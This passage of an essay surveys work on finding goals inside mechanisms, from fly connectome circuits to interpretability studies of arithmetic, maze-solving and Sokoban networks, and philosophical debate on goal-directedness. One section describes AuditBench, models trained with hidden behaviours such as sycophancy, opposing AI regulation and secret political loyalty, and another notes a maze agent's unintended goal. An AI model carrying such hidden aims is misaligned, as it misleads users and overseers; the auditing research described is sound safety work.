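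Liew (2025), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, also obtained orderly maps of orientation from a simulation that combined the fly connectome with standard models of neurons. This simulation is weaker evidence than a recording because it shares some of the prediction's assumptions, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend on training the circuit for a task. The commentary *Linking structure and function* (2025) argues that fly connectomes already show that function can be predicted from structure, and for orientation this now seems right.

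### From a cell's response to its job

The second part of Seung's prediction is harder to test. He proposed that the Dm3 and TmY cells belong to a circuit for *form vision*, the ability to see shapes, partly because they resemble circuits in the visual cortex of mammals. Dm3 cells mostly connect to, and probably inhibit, cells with a different orientation, which could sharpen the preference for one orientation. TmY cells mostly connect to others of their own type and probably excite them, which could help a fly see a contour with gaps in it.

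Recordings of orientation tuning are evidence of what function the cells compute, but they don't settle whether the fly uses that function to recognise shapes. Cells that respond to oriented edges could also help the fly stay level with the horizon. A researcher could test these possibilities by silencing the cells and seeing whether the fly gets worse at telling shapes apart or at flying level.

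A connectome can suggest more about a cell's job when it covers more of the animal. Kyllmann and Keesey describe LT52, a type of visual cell in flies that biologists first noticed in a connectome. Its inputs trace back to sensors in the front legs and to cells that detect moving objects. Its outputs lead to cells that make the fly turn towards objects, and it probably inhibits those cells. The researchers concluded that LT52 stops a fly from turning towards its own leg while grooming. In recordings, the cell did respond strongly to signals about the fly's movement. Silencing it during grooming would test the conclusion more directly.

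Researchers used the connectome to study the neurons that control a fly's *spiracles*, the openings through which it breathes. They predicted that commands for flight would also open the spiracles, and that a separate pathway would close them when the fly was short of water. Kyllmann and Keesey report that later experiments confirmed both predictions.

The spiracles are a particularly clear example of Marr's distinction between what a system does and why. The wiring, together with some physiology, can show that flight commands open them and dehydration closes them. To explain why this is useful, a biologist also has to know that flying uses a lot of oxygen and that open spiracles lose water to dry air. A complete description of the fly's body would include some of this, but not the dryness of the air.

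### The fly's goal neurons

The fly's brain also contains something close to the delivery cart's record of the loading dock. A walking fly can keep to a fixed direction relative to a distant landmark, a behaviour called *menotaxis*. To do this, it must compare the direction it is facing with the direction it should be going. Nanni and Lee (2026) summarise what biologists know about the circuit in *How the fly holds a single goal*.

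One set of neurons, the EPG cells, acts as a compass. At any moment, a single patch of them is active, and the position of this patch, or *bump*, represents the fly's heading. Another set, the FC2 cells, has its own bump, which represents the direction the fly is trying to go. A third set, the PFL3 cells, turns the difference between heading and goal into a command to steer left or right. If the heading is 30 degrees and the goal is 90, the fly needs to turn by 60 degrees. When a gust of wind turns the fly, its heading changes but its goal stays the same, so the PFL3 cells can steer it back on course.

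Mussells Pires and colleagues identified the goal bump in 2024 by imaging the activity of FC2 cells. They also used light to activate the FC2 cells in one column of the structure that contains them. This suppressed FC2 cells in the other columns, with a stronger effect in more distant columns. They proposed that this inhibition keeps the fly to a single goal.

Their result left open whether the FC2 cells select between competing goals or only hold a goal selected elsewhere in the brain. Nanni and Lee looked for an answer in the connectome. The fly's compass can settle on a single heading partly because neighbouring cells excite each other, so a bump of activity that gets slightly ahead grows stronger. A similar network could select a goal. But Nanni and Lee found almost no direct connections among the 85 FC2 cells, and the indirect connections did not provide the necessary local excitation.

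Four cells, called FB5A, seemed to be the main source of inhibition, supplying about 95 per cent of the estimated total. They connect to all 85 FC2 cells and should affect them about equally. Another set of cells, which links FC2 cells that represent nearly opposite directions, supplied the remaining 5 per cent but accounted for most of the increase in inhibition with distance. Nanni and Lee found nearly the same pattern in a second fly's connectome.

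Nanni and Lee then simulated the circuit with two competing goals, starting once with the bump near the left goal and once with it near the right. If the circuit makes lasting choices, the bump should end up in a different place each time. When they added local excitation to an idealised circuit, the two final positions were 114 degrees apart. In simulations based on the fly's wiring, the positions were at most about 24 degrees apart at the standard strength. Making one set of connections several times stronger raised this to 38 degrees, short of the 60 degrees that Nanni and Lee required for a real choice.

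Nanni and Lee conclude that the FC2 cells keep the overall level of activity under control but receive their goal from elsewhere. This is plausible because it relies mainly on absent connections, and a missing connection can rule out a mechanism even when nobody knows the neurons' exact properties. But a connectome can miss electrical connections, which might provide some local excitation. Nobody has measured whether FB5A cells are inhibitory, either. Software predicts that they release the inhibitory chemical GABA. Nanni and Lee suspect that this prediction is wrong, though the cells could inhibit in another way.

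The proposal could be tested by silencing FB5A cells while a fly has two competing goals. If the cells affect all goals equally, activity for both goals should increase but their relative strength should stay the same. If the cells help to choose between goals, silencing them should change which goal is stronger.

### A stored direction and the reason for it

The FC2 bump fits the definition of a represented goal better than anything in the chip does. It stands for a direction, and the circuit uses it to steer the fly that way. It is also a physical state that experimenters can observe and change, unlike a reward inferred from behaviour or, as in Chalk and colleagues' work, from the activity of simulated neurons.

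An investigator can't quite tell from the wiring alone which bump is the goal. The steering cells compare two bumps, and if the diagram is unlabelled she might confuse the goal with the heading, much as someone could swap the labels for beliefs and preferences in Armstrong's diagram. In the fly, she can tell them apart because the heading bump moves when the fly turns, while the goal bump stays where it is. She can see this by watching the neurons and the body together, or work it out if she knows enough about how the fly's senses feed the compass.

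The direction itself is also somewhat ambiguous. If she added 90 degrees to the label of every heading and every goal, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the steering. The labels correspond to real directions only because the sun or some other landmark orients the compass. As with the delivery cart, the mechanism can determine which internal position the fly is steering towards without determining which place or direction in the world that position represents.

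The task that the heading serves is even harder to identify. A fly could hold the same heading to leave a dry area, to reach food or to cross open ground in a straight line, and its FC2 cells might show the same bump of activity in each case. To tell these tasks apart, an investigator has to find out where the goal heading comes from.

Nanni and Lee traced the inputs to FC2 and suggest that the most likely source is a network led by cells called hΔC. Earlier research had found that these cells help to combine information about odours and wind. They also ruled out another proposed source, which supplied less than 0.2 per cent of FC2's input. If the goal does come from cells that respond to odours and wind, it may often direct the fly towards food. This is a useful clue to the task the circuit serves, but it depends on knowing that the smell of food travels downwind, which no map of the fly's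 neurons includes.

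## Looking for goals inside trained networks

The fly connectome left out so much physiology that researchers had to estimate the missing values or assume a task. Artificial networks have no such gaps, because anyone with the files can read every weight and record every *activation*, the number a unit outputs for a given input. They can also change an activation to see the effect. Researchers have used this access to look for algorithms in networks that do arithmetic and for goals in agents that play simple games.

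### How a network learned to add

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

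They had chosen the task and the meaning of every input and output, so they knew the training objective and the intended function before they looked inside. They didn't know the algorithm. It turned out to treat numbers as angles:

1. Turn each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and store its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the two inputs with the identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and the matching identity for the sine.
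3. For each possible answer *c*, compute cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right remainder.
4. Do this for several values of *k*, add up the results and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network mainly used five values of *k*, or *frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Using several helps separate the right answer from nearby wrong ones. If the network had used only *k* = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer one too high would score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one too high scores about −2.

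A sum of these cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while deleting everything else improved it. This is strong evidence about the algorithm because it comes from changing the network's calculations as well as observing them.

The training run also showed how loosely a training objective can constrain the computed function. In about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs but did badly on the others. It built the trigonometric circuit over the next 8,000 passes, and it added unfamiliar pairs correctly only after that. The training objective, which included a penalty on large weights, was the same throughout. Networks trained without this penalty or a similar pressure never got beyond memorising, so describing the objective as "get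 the sums right" leaves out the part that made the network learn to add.

### Two accounts of the same weights

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what seemed to be a second algorithm in similar networks. They called the first one the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers around a circle, but the Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

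For example, on a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint.

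This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 5 and 11 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, but modulo 12 the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. The network compensates for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 33 per cent of the time, and three circles together 91 per cent.

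The Pizza algorithm should also favour the right answer less strongly when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. When the researchers isolated each circle, a formula that included this effect explained about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's outputs, while the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. Small changes in the network's design seemed to determine which algorithm it learned.

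McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since questioned whether the algorithms are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as versions of a more abstract procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For example, if the first two remainders are 3 and 10, the third must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate with the most support across the groups.

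In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza networks, the activity formed a flat disc, as the Pizza account predicts. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

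Both groups had the same weights, so missing information about the mechanism can't explain their disagreement. They disagree partly about how abstractly to describe an algorithm, which further measurement won't settle. But the shape of the activity is a factual matter, and the later measurements weaken the case for two distinct algorithms. Everyone agrees that the networks add, so the dispute isn't about which function they compute.

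### A multiplication network that looked disorderly

Knowing the task made a larger difference in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), which examines a network that multiplies numbers from 1 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Researchers had analysed similar networks with the methods used for addition and found activity spread across all frequencies, so multiplication seemed to require a messier algorithm.

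Nguyen rearranged the numbers before looking for waves. Each number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17. A network that represents 9, 27 and 17 by their exponents 2, 3 and 5 can therefore multiply 9 by 27 by adding 2 and 3.

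When Nguyen kept the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons closely followed a single frequency, but 496 did in the new order. The network had learned nearly the same trigonometric method as the addition networks, and about 80 per cent of repeated training runs produced this result.

Nguyen thought of the new order because the task was multiplication. Knowing the task made the algorithm easier to recognise, but the computed function can be determined without being given the task. There are only 12,544 possible pairs, so an investigator who knew what the symbols stood for could run them all and recognise a multiplication table. Knowing the task matters more in a large network, where nobody can try every input.

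Like the gate that computes either AND or OR, the network can be read as computing more than one function until someone specifies an encoding. Nguyen points out that in the new order, the multiplication table is the addition table for remainders after division by 112. The network therefore performs that addition if the symbol for 17 is read as 5 and the others are relabelled in the same way.

None of these networks stores a target and steers towards it, so they are not evidence about represented goals.

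### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals in an agent from the same project as the CoinRun agent. The agent is a network with 3.5 million weights that takes a picture of a maze as input and chooses a move. In training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

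Mini and colleagues knew the training objective and had two good guesses about the goal before they looked inside the network. They first tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. They could predict which way it would go with 82 per cent accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, so the network seemed to respond to how close the cheese looked.

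They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids called *channels*. Eleven of these had a visible patch of high activation at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these patches, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

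When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. On average, the network took each step towards the chosen square with a probability of about 0.65 when the researchers edited one channel, and about 0.70 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

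The patch could be a represented goal, since it stands for a place and steers the network towards it. It could also be a perception of where the cheese is, since changing what a cheese-seeking agent perceives would redirect it without changing what it wants. Another experiment makes the second reading more plausible. The researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the layer's activity, and when they subtracted that difference, the network often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. If the patch is a perception, whatever makes the network seek cheese lies in the later layers, which turn the patch into a move. The problem of labelling modules as beliefs or preferences therefore also arises in a trained network.

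The researchers found no comparable patch for the corner. Adding a certain pattern of activity pulled the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't push the network away. A general tendency to go up and to the right might not need a stored target. That would be a problem for safety researchers, because the corner was the unintended goal.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Some networks play it well after *model-free* reinforcement learning, which gives them no built-in way to predict the consequences of a move. They do better with extra time to compute before moving, which suggests that they plan.

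In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this by guessing in advance what a plan would contain. For each square, they expected the network to represent the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read these directions from the network's activity. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that were given only the board.

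The directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could also steer the network by changing the planned routes, so the routes affected its behaviour.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found plans that predicted a similar network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, a habit that its training had encouraged and that gave it more time to compute. An observer who assumed the network was trying to finish in as few steps as possible would have taken the circling for a mistake, but looking at the plans shows that the network was using the time to compute.

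Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account so far in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They could read the network's plans directly from individual channels, without probes. A high activation at a square in a "box goes right" channel represents a planned push to the right from that square. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying routes, and tested this classification by erasing what different channels had stored from earlier steps.

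| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 route channels | 57.6% |
| 37 route channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

They also worked out much of the planning algorithm from the weights. Some connections extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, solve a 40-by-40 level by making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. They studied one network closely and found the same main parts in four others.

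### Whether the Sokoban network has its own objective

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activations in the route channels also work as estimates of value, since they affect which push the network chooses. If so, these values differ from the training objective. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the activations don't get weaker as routes get longer.

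The network still tends to choose short routes, because its search usually connects a box to a nearby target before a distant one. The researchers confirmed this by arranging for the network to take the longer of two routes. Someone watching it play would conclude that it preferred short routes, even though its stored values alone suggest that it is indifferent to length. The preference comes from how the search works, and the network doesn't need to represent it.

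This makes it hard to divide the network into a reward function and a planner, because the preference for short routes could count as part of the reward or as a bias in the planner.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence for search is strong, but the evidence for an objective is weaker, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented function that scores the options, and here the same activations serve as both the plan and its score. The network represents the target squares and builds routes back from them, but as with the cheese, this could be knowledge of where the targets are rather than a goal of putting boxes on them.

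### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

Nobody has traced the workings of a large language model as completely as those of the Sokoban network. Researchers can instead train a model to behave in a particular way and see whether an investigator who hasn't been told about the behavior can discover it. This tests discovery more directly than the arithmetic studies, in which the researchers knew the task from the start.

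*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models defer too readily to users, some oppose AI regulation, and some have a secret loyalty in international politics. An AI agent interacts with a model over several turns, using whatever tools the researchers have given it, and then predicts the hidden behaviour.

The investigator succeeded most often with black-box tools, which don't look inside the model. This shows that today's behavioural tools are more useful to such an investigator than today's tools for examining a network's internals, but it doesn't show that the internals lack the answer. The researchers found that a tool could point to the right behaviour without the investigator making good use of it.

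These audits mainly examine what function the model computes. A model might argue against regulation because it represents a future without regulation and chooses words that would help bring it about. Or training might have made those arguments more likely without the model representing any such future. An investigator who reported that the model opposed regulation would be equally correct in both cases. The difference would matter if the model could take actions as well as produce text, because a model that represents a goal might pursue it by other means.

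### Three descriptions of a hungry mouse

Some philosophers doubt that there is a definite goal to find. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They criticise, among others, a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well.

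Their granularity problem starts with a mouse heading for a piece of cheese:

1. The mouse's goal might be to get this particular piece, to get any cheese or to relieve its hunger.
2. All three goals predict that it will go to the cheese.
3. A measure of how well a goal predicts the mouse's movements therefore can't tell them apart.
4. Someone can always describe a goal more finely, for instance by adding that the mouse wants the cheese now.
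5. So the choice of goal depends partly on the person who is modelling the mouse.

The best reply is that the three goals would produce the same behaviour only in this situation. An experimenter could replace the cheese with another piece or feed the mouse first. If the mouse wanted that particular piece, it should ignore the replacement. If it wanted to relieve its hunger, it should lose interest after a meal. A complete account of the mechanism covers what the system would do in such cases, so it can rule out many descriptions that fit the original behaviour.

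This reply leaves some ambiguity. If the mouse could never tell cheese from a perfect imitation, no test of its behaviour would show which of the two it wanted. But a goal can be real without being completely precise. Someone who wants a cup of coffee may not care which cup it comes in, so it would be a mistake to keep asking which cup she really wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument supports the view that "What is its goal?" may have more than one right answer, but it doesn't imply that goals are subjective or that all answers are equally good. The distance between two towns depends on whether one measures it by road or in a straight line, but both distances are facts about the towns. Similarly, once someone has specified a goal and a set of situations, how well that goal predicts the system's behaviour is a fact about the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that several interpretations can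 be equally valid if each predicts well.

### Their case against looking inside

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to searching a network for goals is that different mechanisms can implement the same goal, so there may be no common sign to look for. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

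This result is weak evidence that the weights don't contain the answer. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, so their raw weights are hard to compare. Running each network on data from both tasks would be a more direct test. If it could do only one of them, its weights would determine which. If it could do both equally well, the only thing left to find might be which data it was trained on, which a complete description of its mechanism doesn't include.

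Their other objections are stronger. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, so part of its goal would depend on what the yellow things around it are. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether the delivery cart's stored position represents a dock or just a point on a floor plan. They also cite a study in which mouse brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A search for represented goals would miss such a case, and might also miss the maze network's tendency to go to the corner.

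Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. This would help predict what a system will do, but two different goals can produce the same behavior in a simulation, as they did in CoinRun's training levels.

### Separating wants from beliefs

Researchers in *high-level interpretability* are more optimistic. They are looking for a definition of an internal objective that would let them detect one without first working out everything else in the network. Different networks can store a target in different ways, so the definition would have to rely on what a state does rather than what it looks like. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes a related distinction, borrowed from linguistics and logic, between the form of a goal representation and its meaning. In the maze network, the form is a patch of high activation on a grid, but the meaning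 is harder to establish.

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious aim, which he calls *propositional interpretability*. Researchers would describe a network in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that the cheese is in the corner or wanting to reach it. Ideally, they could keep a running log of a system's attitudes, which would have to include both the content of each state and the attitude the system takes towards it. For the maze network, researchers have good evidence of the content, which is the position of the cheese, but they can't yet say whether the attitude is closer to belief or desire.

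Reading a network's beliefs could make its goals easier to identify, since goals are hard to infer from behaviour in large part because we don't know which actions are mistakes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries this with a language model that navigates a grid. The researchers decode the model's internal map of the grid and judge its moves against that map instead of the real one. An agent that walks into a dead end may be pursuing its goal sensibly with a wrong map. This narrows the choice of planner, but only if the decoded map is what the agent believes.

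Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out what different kinds of evidence about mechanisms can support. Two of their principles are particularly useful for studying goals. First, a network may contain information that it doesn't use. A probe that can read the position of the cheese from a network's activity doesn't show that the position affects its moves. Second, showing that a component affects behaviour doesn't show what the component does. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovers. The immediate effect occurs partly because silencing the region disturbs other regions.

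Mini and colleagues' edits meet the first requirement, because changing the patch changed where the network went. They don't fully meet the second, because editing either a perception of cheese or a goal of reaching it would change where the network went. A network trained to fetch either cheese or a key, depending on a signal, could help distinguish the two. A patch in that network would be more like a perception if it marked the cheese whatever the signal, and more like a goal if it moved to the key when the signal specified the key.
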